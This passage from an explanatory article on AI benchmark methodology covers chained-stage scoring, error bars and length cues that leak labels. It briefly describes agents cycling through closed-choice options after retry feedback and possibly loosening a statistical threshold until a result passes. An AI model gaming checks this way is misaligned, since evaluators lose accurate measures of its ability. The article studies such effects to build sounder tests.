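| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 13.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 82.9 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

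Most models detect lesions fairly well but are close to chance on the yes-or-no question of whether an outline needs revision. Accuracy then drops sharply at stage 3. Some of the later drop comes from the scoring, since blind guessing would pass half of the cases at stage 2 but well under 1% at stage 4, where four answers have to be right. Newer models have come out since June, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

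The end-to-end score can rise between stages 3 and 4 because half of the cases at stage 4 skipped stage 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed stage 4 in 20.2% of cases with an accurate outline and 3.2% of cases with a faulty one.

Correcting earlier errors raises the average score by 6.9 points at stage 2, 1.1 points at stage 3 and 10.0 points at stage 4. Choi and colleagues conclude from the small gain at stage 3 that the models can't revise outlines, regardless of how they did on earlier stages. The oracle-passed score of 2.1% is better evidence for this, because it shows that the models almost never pass even when every earlier answer is corrected. The gain can't be larger than that score.

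They also infer that stages 2 and 4 are more vulnerable to earlier errors. This is less convincing for stage 2, where end-to-end scoring removes only about a seventh of the passes, compared with about half at stage 3 (from 2.1% to 1.0%).

The gain also mixes two effects. An early mistake may mislead the model later on, and end-to-end scoring takes away the later marks even if the mistake had no influence. The researchers could separate the two with a third score, computed by leaving the model's mistakes in the conversation and marking each later answer on its own merits. Comparing this score with the oracle-passed one would show how much the early mistakes harm the later answers.

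A model's tendency to repeat the same answer can also distort chain scores. Choi and colleagues calculate a model's depth, the average number of stages it passes in a row before its first error. MedGemma1.5-4B, a small medical model, has the greatest depth on the path with faulty outlines, at 1.84 out of 4. It reported a lesion in every X-ray that had one and in nearly every X-ray that didn't, and it called for revising about 84% of outlines whether or not they were faulty. On this path "yes" is the right answer at both of the first two stages, so a model that always answers "yes" reaches a depth of 2 without using the image. Reporting each path separately, as Choi and colleagues do, makes this bias visible.

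### Why separate accuracies can't simply be multiplied

Estimating end-to-end success by multiplying the stages' separately measured accuracies assumes that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. Under this assumption, four stages with 90% accuracy each give an end-to-end success rate of 65.6%. Forecasts of how agents will do on long tasks often start from the same assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives a similar relationship by also assuming that agents never correct themselves, but finds that real models' accuracy changes from step to step.

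*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin flip to show that multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give the wrong joint success rate. If two steps each succeed half the time, multiplication predicts that both will succeed in a quarter of runs. But the true rate is one half if both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

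The same thing happens with hard cases. Suppose a model takes 100 cases through four stages and fails ten at each. If it fails the same ten every time, 90 cases pass the whole chain. If it fails a different ten at each stage, only 60 pass. So 90% accuracy at each of the four stages can mean anything from 60% to 90% end to end.

Even moderate differences in difficulty matter. Suppose a model always passes every stage on half of the cases, and passes each stage 80% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 90% at each stage, but its end-to-end success is 70.5% rather than 65.6%:

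$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.0^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^4) = 0.705$$

In CheXpercept, for example, GPT-5.4's accuracies on the four stage 4 questions are 68.7%, 58.2%, 78.6% and 79.3%. These multiply to 24.9%, but the model gets all four right on 31.5% of X-rays. For Gemma4-31B, the product is 15.8% and the actual rate is 28.7%. These are oracle-passed results, so uncorrected mistakes don't explain the difference. The models probably tend to miss several questions on the same difficult X-rays. The answers are also related, since a lesion in only one lung can't occupy more than three of the six zones.

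Wan and colleagues found a larger gap on web-service tasks. Excluding groups of chains that no model passed, the 19 models they tested passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. The chain pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtask pass rates.

Shared difficulty may explain only part of this gap. The grader checks the end of the chain and the earlier results it depends on, not all 20 subtasks. Successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls, so many agents evidently reached the end without completing every subtask separately. If so, the product overestimates how much work the chain requires.

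A chain can also do worse than the product predicts, for example if passing results from one stage to the next introduces new errors.

### Testing the same stages alone and together

To measure how much is lost in a chain, researchers can test the same stages separately and in a chain. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with seven stages of fruit fly research in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. The pipeline starts with video of flies whose neurons scientists activate with light. AI agents must write software that tracks the flies, measures their movements and tests whether the activation changed how they walk.

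The researchers tested the agents on each stage alone, then on the whole pipeline. They also replaced some of the intermediate results in the pipelines the agents had built with correct ones. The table shows average scores over three attempts at the last stage, the statistical comparison. A score of 1.0 is a pass.

| Input to the last stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
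| Stage tested alone | 1.000 | 0.733 |
| Agent's own results from the whole pipeline | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Same pipeline, correct fly tracking | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| Same pipeline, all earlier results correct | 0.933 | 0.833 |

Correcting the first stage, body tracking, barely helped, even though no agent had passed it, because later stages introduced errors of their own. Correcting everything before the last stage recovered most of the lost score. Codex then scored at least as well as it had on the last stage alone, so earlier errors can account for its failure. Claude Code still scored slightly lower than it had on that stage alone, which may mean that its statistical code was also worse, but with only three attempts the difference could be chance.

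Some stages got worse without receiving any bad input. Horstmann and colleagues graded the agents' software for locating the flies' body parts on separate test data, so tracking errors couldn't affect the result. Claude Code's score still fell from 1.38 when it built only this stage to 0.70 when it built the full pipeline. It also trained its models for less time when it had the whole pipeline to build. Across the agents, nearly half the model files submitted for two of the stages didn't follow the required format.

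Performance can drop along a chain because errors carry over from earlier steps, or because a long job makes an agent do worse on steps it could do well separately. Separate items, such as PhageBench's, can't reveal this second effect. Replacing earlier answers with correct ones doesn't fully remove it, because the agent still has the long job to do.

Researchers can also insert a mistake instead of correcting one. Santos (2026) did this in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, adding one false but correctly formatted record to the work of agents that decide how sales tax applies to transactions between countries. Accuracy fell in every set-up, and fell most where several specialised agents divided the work. Santos chose the false record, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the fall.

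Repeated runs of the same task can also separate carried-over errors from hard cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites such an analysis for Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. With the model and task held constant, an agent that departed from the standard sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it again on the next call.

### Single-pass and gated scoring

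Shaked and Nagisetty use neither end-to-end nor oracle-passed scoring. Each OmicsBench subtask receives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a task's score is the average over its subtasks:

$$S = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} s_v$$

V is the set of subtasks and s_v is the score on subtask v. An early failure doesn't automatically lower the agent's later scores, but it may do so if the agent builds on a bad result.

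The researchers ran every task in two modes. In single-pass mode, the agent gets no feedback and moves on after one answer. In gated mode, an agent whose answer scores below 0.7 is told that it fell short, but not what the correct answer is. The agent has up to three attempts, and the best one counts.

The test covered twelve models, two of them with more than one harness, the software that lets a model run as an agent. Average scores for the 14 combinations of model and harness ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 in single-pass mode and from 0.54 to 0.67 in gated mode. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average in both modes and Grok 4.3 had the lowest. Retries raised each combination's average by 0.09 to 0.13.

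Every combination scored lower on subtasks that depended on earlier ones than on independent ones. Scores also fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first and second subtasks of a session. Errors carrying forward could explain both results, but dependent subtasks may also be harder in themselves, and they come later, when the agent has more to keep track of. Shaked and Nagisetty could test these explanations by giving agents the correct earlier answers, as Choi and colleagues do.

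Gated mode doesn't fill this gap. Only 22 to 34% of subtasks reached the threshold after three attempts, compared with 15 to 24% after one. When all three attempts fail, the agent continues from the best of them, so much of the later work still starts from a result below the threshold.

### How retries reward guessing

Retries are especially unreliable on closed-choice questions, where the agent picks from a list. Suppose a question has c options, one of them correct. An agent that guesses and never repeats an answer will find the right one within m attempts with probability

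$$P = \frac{m}{c}$$

for m no larger than c. With four options and three attempts, its chance of success rises from 25% to 75%. With two options, it is certain to succeed by the second attempt, since being told that one answer is wrong reveals the other. The agent needs no biology for this, so the feedback itself has become a shortcut.

Shaked and Nagisetty noticed that agents tended to work through the options in this way, so they excluded the 177 subtasks with only closed-choice answers when they analysed how scores changed across turns, dependencies and retries. This removed more than a quarter of the subtasks, but kept guessing from being mistaken for recovery from an error. The 177 subtasks still count towards the overall averages of 0.54 to 0.67.

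Open answers are harder to guess, but an agent could still loosen a statistical threshold until its gene list passed, without understanding what was wrong with the analysis. Shaked and Nagisetty therefore treat the gain from retries as an upper limit on how much feedback helps agents recover. They suggest comparing it with the gain from retries without feedback, which would show how much of the improvement comes from having more attempts.

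### Counting tasks, not answers

Linked stages also affect how precisely a benchmark measures a model. The usual margin of error is calculated as if every score were independent. Seven subtasks on the same kidney data aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands the data may fail all of them. Three runs of the same task aren't either, because a hard task is hard every time.

Shaked and Nagisetty therefore average the three runs of each task and calculate the uncertainty from the 97 task scores. Their 95% confidence interval is

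$$\bar{S} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{97}}$$

where S̄ is the average score and s is the standard deviation of the task scores. If s were 0.20, the margin would be 0.040. Counting all 291 runs as independent would shrink it to 0.023 without adding a single new task.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for items that come in groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage:

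$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, s_i,c is the score on item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The second term adds up how much the scores on pairs of items in the same cluster vary together. It is close to zero when the scores vary independently and increases the standard error when they rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one.

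The right unit is whatever the designers would have to replace to rebuild the test with new material. For OmicsBench it is the task, and for an average over all 10,400 CheXpercept questions it would be the X-ray. APIFlow-Bench has even fewer independent units, because all the subtasks in a chain share one simulated environment. Wan and colleagues ran each model five times on the 20-subtask chains from 11 environments. Treating the 55 runs as independent would have made their confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. With the environment as the unit, the intervals of all 19 models overlap.

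More runs help only up to a point. If each of n tasks gets K runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Var(x) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the model, and E[σ²] is the average variation between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second source of variance. In an example from Miller, questions are graded pass or fail, and the model's chance of passing them is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even unlimited runs would then remove only two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

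Comparisons between models can be more precise than their separate scores, because the same tasks are often hard for different models. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and calculating the uncertainty from those differences. For a workflow benchmark, this means averaging each model's scores over a task's stages and runs, then taking one difference per task.

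## How input length gives away the answer

Every input has a length, so a length cue can appear in a benchmark on any subject. Designers usually introduce it by accident when they collect or build their items.

### How length comes to predict the label

Classes often differ in length because they come from different sources. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines a collection of 10,083 Urdu news articles that researchers use to train and test fake-news detectors. The real articles come from the websites of newspapers and news channels and average 35 words, probably because breaking news tends to be brief. The fake ones come from fact-checking portals and social media and average 117 words.

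Designers can also create a length cue when they make positive items by adding material. In the lease test, the extra page identified every positive item. PhageBench's contamination task has the same risk, because joining host DNA to a phage sequence makes the sequence longer unless the designer also removes something.

Sometimes the classes naturally differ in length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) describe this problem in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*. They encountered it while building an early warning system for very costly insurance claims, because the files for those claims differ in length from the files for ordinary ones. In PhageBench's completeness task, partial genomes will tend to be shorter than complete ones.

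Length can also be legitimate evidence. A biologist who recognises the type of phage can compare the fragment's length with that of known relatives and estimate how much is missing. Labelling every sequence above 30,000 bases as complete doesn't require identifying the phage, so it is a shortcut if the intended capability is judging completeness from the genome's contents.

### The length-only baseline

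The length-only baseline is the best score reachable by a rule that sees only how long the input is. Designers can estimate it from a histogram. They sort the items into length ranges, count the classes in each range, and let the rule answer with the most common class there. Its accuracy is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\max_{y} n_{b,y}$$

N is the number of items, and n_b,y is the number of items of class y in length range b. An invented screening test has 100 phage sequences and 100 sequences of other DNA.

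| Length in bases | Phage | Other DNA | Rule's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500–5,000 | 10 | 40 | Other | 40 |
| 5,001–15,000 | 20 | 30 | Other | 30 |
| 15,001–30,000 | 40 | 20 | Phage | 40 |
| 30,001–50,000 | 30 | 10 | Phage | 30 |

The rule gets 140 of 200 items right, or 70%, even though the classes are perfectly balanced. A model that scored 71% on this test would barely beat a rule that reads no DNA.

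With two classes of equal size, the baseline depends only on how far their length distributions overlap:

$$B = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)$$

Here p_b and q_b are the shares of each class that fall in range b. In the example the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, which again gives 70%. Complete overlap gives 50%, and no overlap gives 100%.

Comparing the classes' average lengths can miss a length shortcut. Suppose half the phage sequences have 10,000 bases and half have 50,000, while all the other sequences have 30,000. Both classes average 30,000 bases, but a rule that labels every sequence as phage unless it has 30,000 bases gets every item right.

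The estimate also depends on the width of the ranges. If each range is so narrow that it holds a single item, the formula gives 100% for any data, while very wide ranges can hide a real cue. Setting the rule on half of the items and scoring it on the other half gives a safer estimate.

Some designers report a fixed length rule instead. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a test of cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its designers tried a rule that labelled the longest statements as following, the middling ones as contradictions and the shortest as neither. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the positives that it finds):

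$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The rule's F1, averaged over the three classes and weighted by class size, was 51.0% before the designers filtered the items and 39.0% on the standard set afterwards. On the hard set it was 54.0%, so the rule did best on the items meant to be hardest. The designers attribute this to a surplus of "follows" items in that set. A fixed rule gives only a lower limit on how well length alone can predict the answer, because another rule may do better.

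### What trained classifiers learn from length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested how far a model will rely on length when the training data allow it. They used the language model RoBERTa, an encoder, which turns a text into numbers that a small added component uses to predict a label. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) using four public datasets. In two of them, the model classifies Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. In the other two, QNLI and MNLI, it judges how two pieces of text relate.

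The researchers first altered the training data so that texts in different classes did not overlap in length. From the Amazon data, for example, they kept only negative reviews longer than 92 tokens (words or parts of words) and positive reviews shorter than that. They chose 92 because that cut-off made a length-only rule most accurate. They then tested the model on reviews that followed the same length pattern, on reviews that reversed it, and on the ordinary test set, which contains both kinds.

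| Dataset | Length rule kept | Length rule reversed | Ordinary test set | Ordinary test set, unaltered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100.0% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 94.7% |
| Yelp | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 97.6% |
| QNLI | 100.0% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 100.0% | 13.3% | 34.1% | 82.9% |

A model that had learned nothing would get about half of the reversed Amazon reviews right. A score of 0% means the model relied entirely on length, not on what the reviewers wrote. The reversed reviews are not unusually hard, since a model trained on the unaltered data scored 94.1% on them.

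Real classes rarely separate this cleanly by length, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also varied how much the lengths overlapped. These are the results for Amazon reviews, each from a single training run.

| Overlap of lengths in training | Length rule kept | Length rule reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (unaltered) | 95% | 94% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

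At 80% overlap, the reversed score has already dropped by 17 points, while the score with the rule kept has risen. A developer who splits one biased dataset into training and test portions will see only the second score, which looks like an improvement.

### Models that only receive a prompt

These models were fine-tuned encoders, which learned the length rule from thousands of labelled examples. A prompted model has not trained on the benchmark's items, so this result alone does not show that it uses length.

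*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) tested an intermediate case, where the prompt includes solved examples. Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters were each given 16 examples, with the longest items taken from one class and the shortest from the other. The models then did worse on test items whose length did not match the examples from their class. The effect generally appeared at about eight examples and grew with more. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to cause it. Larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible, but the largest in that comparison had only 6.7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models probably have.

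PhageBench's prompts contain no solved examples, so a model can't learn from them which class is longer. A length cue therefore raises its score only if the model already tends to associate longer sequences with the correct class. For example, a tendency to call long sequences phages would raise a model's score on the invented screening test, but would lower it if the other DNA were the longer class.

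### A cue in the data and a model's use of it

A length cue in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it, which is much harder to establish than the cue itself. Haroon fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on the Urdu articles and tested it on a second Urdu collection, where both classes average 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 99.7% of the 13,388 articles fake, although only half of them are. A model that had learned to treat long articles as fake would produce this result, and Haroon concludes that the length cue caused it.

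Two of Haroon's other results make that less certain. Cutting every article in the first collection to at most 50 words, before both training and testing, lowered the F1 only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model evidently did well without the full difference in length, though some difference remained because many real articles are shorter than 50 words.

Haroon also trained a model on WELFake, an English collection whose fake articles are only 1.3 times as long as the real ones. That model, too, gave nearly every article in a different collection the same label. Length probably doesn't explain this result, because the model received only the first 256 tokens of each article. Most WELFake articles are probably longer than that, so most of the inputs would have been the same length. Differences in topic or style between two collections can apparently cause the same failure, and they may have contributed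 to the Urdu result.

### Word counts in software security

Tests of software security offer more detailed evidence. A typical item is a function, a named block of code that does one job. The system must say whether the function contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained a simple classifier on three popular datasets of such functions. Its input was how often each word occurred, without word order, so it had no access to what the code does. The table compares its F1 with the best published result and with the F1 of a system that calls every function vulnerable, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of vulnerable functions.

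| Dataset | Share vulnerable | Word counts | Best published | Calling everything vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, the word-count classifier performs nearly as well as the best detector, which is strong evidence of shortcuts in that dataset. F1 is not very informative on Devign, since labeling everything vulnerable scores slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative there. The word-count classifier reaches 63% and the best detector 68%, compared with 52% for always answering "not vulnerable". On DiverseVul, word counts gave the classifier almost no usable signal.

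Risse and colleagues also read 300 functions that the datasets label as vulnerable. They could confirm a flaw in only 151, and each time they needed to see code outside the function. For example, a function may crash if it receives a zero, but that matters only if some other part of the program can send it one. Because the function alone rarely shows whether it is vulnerable, a detector that sees nothing else seems unlikely to score very high without using shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they did not prove that the leading detectors rely on word counts or similar cues.

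Word counts add up to the length of the function, so the classifier could have used length. But they also show which words occur, so they aren't a length-only baseline either.

### Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions

Length can give away the answer even in a paired test, which guards against such cues by setting each vulnerable function beside its repaired version. The two versions share their author, their purpose and most of their words, but programmers often repair a flaw by adding a check, which makes the function longer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) found that the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter function as the vulnerable one therefore scores 0.875 without reading any code.

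Prompted models did not benefit from the length cue. Six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on the same 1,000 pairs, where chance is 0.50. A model that gives both versions in a pair the same verdict earns half a point. One reason for the low scores is that the models were given each function separately for a yes-or-no answer, so even a model that judged purely by length would usually give the same verdict to two versions that differ by a few lines.

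A graded score is more exposed to the length shortcut, because a slight tendency to rate shorter functions higher is enough to put most pairs in the right order. Cichoń and Dmitruk got such a score from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Across 67 models, the probes ordered 76% to 83% of all pairs correctly, which is worse than the length rule. To test whether the probes relied on length, the researchers looked at two subsets.

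| Pairs | Number | Probe (median of 67 models) | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The versions differ in length by less than 5% | 564 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| The vulnerable version is longer | 125 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probe detects content that length does not explain, but only for repairs that add code. When the repair removed code, the probe performed close to chance. It may have learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs typically add.

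The result for the close pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 125 of the 1,000 pairs have a longer vulnerable version, so the repaired version must be longer in at least 439 of the 564 close pairs. A rule that compared exact lengths would thus score at least 0.78 on these pairs, as high as the probe. The researchers give length a score of 0.5 here, apparently because they treat lengths within 5% of each other as equal. A probe may well be unable to detect such small differences, but the 5% tolerance does not remove the cue, because the repaired version is still usually longer.

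### Difficulty, association and dependence

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating fix reversal* that researchers need to examine separately whether models struggle with long inputs, whether length predicts the label in the data, and whether a model depends on length for its answers.

CodeBERT, an encoder for program code, processes only the first 510 tokens of a function. In 79% of the vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens, the whole repair lies beyond that point, so CodeBERT receives the same input before and after the repair. It therefore can't distinguish the two versions, even though it isn't using a shortcut.

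Researchers often check difficulty by breaking accuracy down by input length. Hou and colleagues do this for four of PhageBench's five tasks and report that completeness estimation gets worse as sequences get longer. They attribute this to trouble relating distant parts of a genome, which may be right, but accuracy at a given length also depends on which classes are common at that length. If most long sequences are complete and a model seldom answers "complete", its accuracy will fall with length even if long sequences are no harder.

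Bian and colleagues examined the association between length and label in PrimeVul, a large collection of functions from real programs. In its training set, the share of vulnerable functions rises from 0.27% in the shortest of five length ranges to 9.38% in the longest. They measured the effect on test scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 by chance. They also calculated AUROC for functions of nearly equal length and counted how often the vulnerable version in a pair got the higher score.

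| Method | AUROC, all functions | AUROC, similar lengths | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (longer means vulnerable) | 0.813 | 0.502 | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 | 41.9% |

The first column suggests that CodeBERT has learned little beyond function length, while the second shows that it keeps some of its skill when length doesn't help. Longer functions are more often vulnerable across the whole collection, but within a pair the vulnerable version is usually the shorter one. A detector that has learned to flag long functions therefore scores higher on the first test and lower on the paired one.

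CodeBERT's poor result on pairs is consistent with a dependence on length, but a repair changes a function's content as well as its length. To separate the two, Bian and colleagues used comments, which are notes for programmers that don't affect what the program does. In 133 pairs where the repaired version was longer, they inserted comments from unrelated functions into the vulnerable version, at the place where the repair would go. The table shows how often four fine-tuned models scored the vulnerable version higher.

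| Model | No comments | Same comments in both versions | Vulnerable version padded to equal length | Vulnerable version padded until longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 20% | 83% | 91% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 23% | 77% | 89% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 30% | 56% | 70% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 33% | 49% | 59% |

The padding did not make the vulnerable functions any more or less vulnerable, so a detector that responded only to flaws would have ranked the functions in the same order as before. Bian and colleagues conclude that length is the main reason these models rank repaired functions as more dangerous.

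The wording of the comments also seems to matter. When the researchers used comments containing only hyphens, CodeT5 still reached 92% with the longest padding, but CodeBERT reached only 45%, and the length difference barely affected the other two models. The evidence for a pure length effect is therefore strong for CodeT5, moderate for CodeBERT and weak for the other two. The 133 pairs are also an extreme sample, since CodeBERT ordered only 12% of them correctly, compared with 41.9% of all test pairs.

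Bian and colleagues also changed the training data. In BigVul, the share of vulnerable functions is 6.1 times as high in the longest length range as in the shortest. They raised this ratio to 32.6, mainly by removing vulnerable functions from the shorter ranges, and retrained CodeBERT. The share of pairs it ordered correctly in the same test set fell from 60.2% to 52.7%. This supports the view that detectors learn to depend on length because it is associated with vulnerability in the training data.

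Padding works for code because comments add length without changing what the program does. DNA has no equivalent filler, since every added base becomes part of the sequence the model has to judge, and a stretch of foreign bases would look like contamination. For a benchmark such as PhageBench, removing the length cue from the items is therefore easier than testing whether a model would use it.

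## Sampling methods that remove the length cue

Length matching means choosing test items so that every class has the same distribution of input lengths. A designer can do this by discarding items, pairing them or truncating them. Weighting the items when calculating the score has much the same effect. All of these methods can leave other differences between the classes, and some create new ones.

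### Equal class counts in length bins

The simplest method uses length ranges, or bins.

1. Choose the bin boundaries before looking at any model's results.
2. Count the items of each class in each bin.
3. In each bin, keep every item of the smaller class and draw the same number at random from the larger one.
4. Recalculate the length-only baseline on the items that remain.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 items of class A, which are mostly short, and 1,000 of class B, which are mostly long.

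| Bin | Class A | Class B | Length rule correct before | Kept from each class | Length rule correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Third | 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Longest | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 of 2,000 | 600 | 600 of 1,200 |

The length rule's score falls from 70% to 50%, but the designer loses 800 items. The remaining items vary less in length, since two thirds of them are now in the middle bins. A designer who wants to report accuracy for each bin might keep 100 items per class in all four, which leaves 800 in total. If a bin contains only one class, the designer has to drop it, and the test then can't measure accuracy on inputs of that length.

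In *GraphTFactor*, Amato, Calderaro and colleagues (2026) used this method on a test of programs that recognise transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. They sorted the proteins by length into 50 bins and capped both classes in each bin at the size of the smaller one. An existing program, DeepTFactor, was 96.3% accurate on the original proteins from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) but 91.7% after length matching. Transcription factors in this group are longer than other proteins (a median of 407 amino acids against 326), so the researchers suggest that DeepTFactor had relied partly on length.

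The drop is hard to interpret because the class ratio changed too. The original data had about three other proteins for every transcription factor, and the matched data had one. A program that is better at recognising the more common class will lose accuracy on an equal mix even if it never uses length. This may have happened to GraphTFactor, the researchers' own program, whose accuracy on virus proteins fell from 97.5% to 95.3%. On the original virus data, one version of it already had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 95.4%. The new class ratio could therefore explain the whole drop, although the length test may have used a different version. It would be better to compare the matched data with a random sample of the same size and 1:1 ratio but unmatched lengths.

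The protein data also show why designers should match lengths within each stratum. Across all organisms, the two classes have almost the same median length (281 and 286 amino acids) because transcription factors are longer than other proteins in eukaryotes but shorter in bacteria and archaea (207 against 273). A model that can tell a bacterial protein from an animal one could still use length to predict the class. *ProtiGeno* (2023), which presents a program for finding short genes, avoids this problem by matching the lengths of coding and noncoding DNA separately for each genome.

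### Differences inside a bin

With equal class counts in every bin, a rule that uses only the bin can't beat chance, but a rule that uses the exact length still may. Suppose that in every bin, 60% of the class A items are in the shorter half and 60% of the class B items are in the longer half. A rule that guesses A for the shorter half and B for the longer half scores 60%. A similar imbalance is likely in the four-bin example, because class A becomes rarer from one bin to the next and probably within each bin too.

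A designer can test for a remaining length cue by halving the width of the bins and recalculating the baseline, or by training a simple classifier on exact length and scoring it on unseen items. With 1,200 balanced items, blind guessing scores between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. Shuffling the labels many times and retraining the classifier each time gives a more reliable range for a particular dataset. If the classifier trained on the original labels scores above that range, length still predicts the label.

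Narrower bins reduce the remaining cue, but they usually cost more items because more of them will contain few examples of one class.

### Pairing items of similar length

Nearest-length matching does not use bins. The designer takes an item from one class, finds the unused item in the other class that is closest in length, and accepts the pair if the difference is below a set maximum. The designer then discards any items left without a match. A percentage usually works better as the maximum than a fixed number, because a difference of 500 bases is trivial between long genomes but large between short fragments.

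The number of pairs can depend on the order in which the designer matches the items. Suppose two phage sequences have 20,000 and 23,000 bases, two other sequences have 22,000 and 26,000, and the maximum gap is 3,000. Starting with the shorter phage gives two pairs, 20,000 with 22,000 and 23,000 with 26,000. Starting with the longer phage pairs it with the 22,000-base sequence, which leaves the shorter phage without a match inside the maximum gap.

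Medical researchers use the same procedure to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, and they call the maximum gap a caliper. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, simulated studies of 100 to 400 patients and matched each dataset 100 times in random order. In the worst setting, the middle 95% of the estimated treatment effects typically covered a range 1.25 wide, on a scale where 1 means no effect. A researcher could therefore try different orders and pick a convenient answer. Maruo and colleagues recommend either fixing the order in advance, from the lowest score to the highest, or taking the median result of many random orders.

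Most benchmarks have more items than these studies had patients, so their scores should vary less. The advice to fix the order still applies, because a designer who tries several orders could choose the test set on which a favoured model does best. *Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational Transplantation Studies* describes an alternative, optimal matching, which minimises the total difference across all pairs. It would keep both pairs in the phage example.

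Even a small gap in length can be a cue. In the software tests, the repaired version of a function was usually longer than the vulnerable one, even when their lengths differed by less than 5%. The designer should also check that the positive item is longer in about half of the pairs.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

A designer can also make two versions of the same item that differ only in the feature being tested. This controls for subject and style as well as length, provided that the edit replaces material instead of adding it. In the lease test, the designer could replace a page about parking with one containing an early-termination clause, so that both versions have nine pages. She should also swap an unrelated page into the same place in the negative version, in case the swap leaves a trace such as a break in the numbering.

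Such pairs are harder to make when the label depends on the whole input. Nobody can turn a phage genome into a bacterial one by changing a few genes, so a screening test needs another method.

### Cutting items to a target length

Random cropping is useful when one class has much longer material than the other. The designer draws a length at random from the lengths of the shorter class, then cuts a piece of that length from a random starting point in a longer source. *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012) describes an early example, in which the task was to distinguish DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* from human exons, the parts of a gene that remain after a cell edits its copy. The bacterial pieces had the same length distribution as the exons, so length could not be used to tell them apart.

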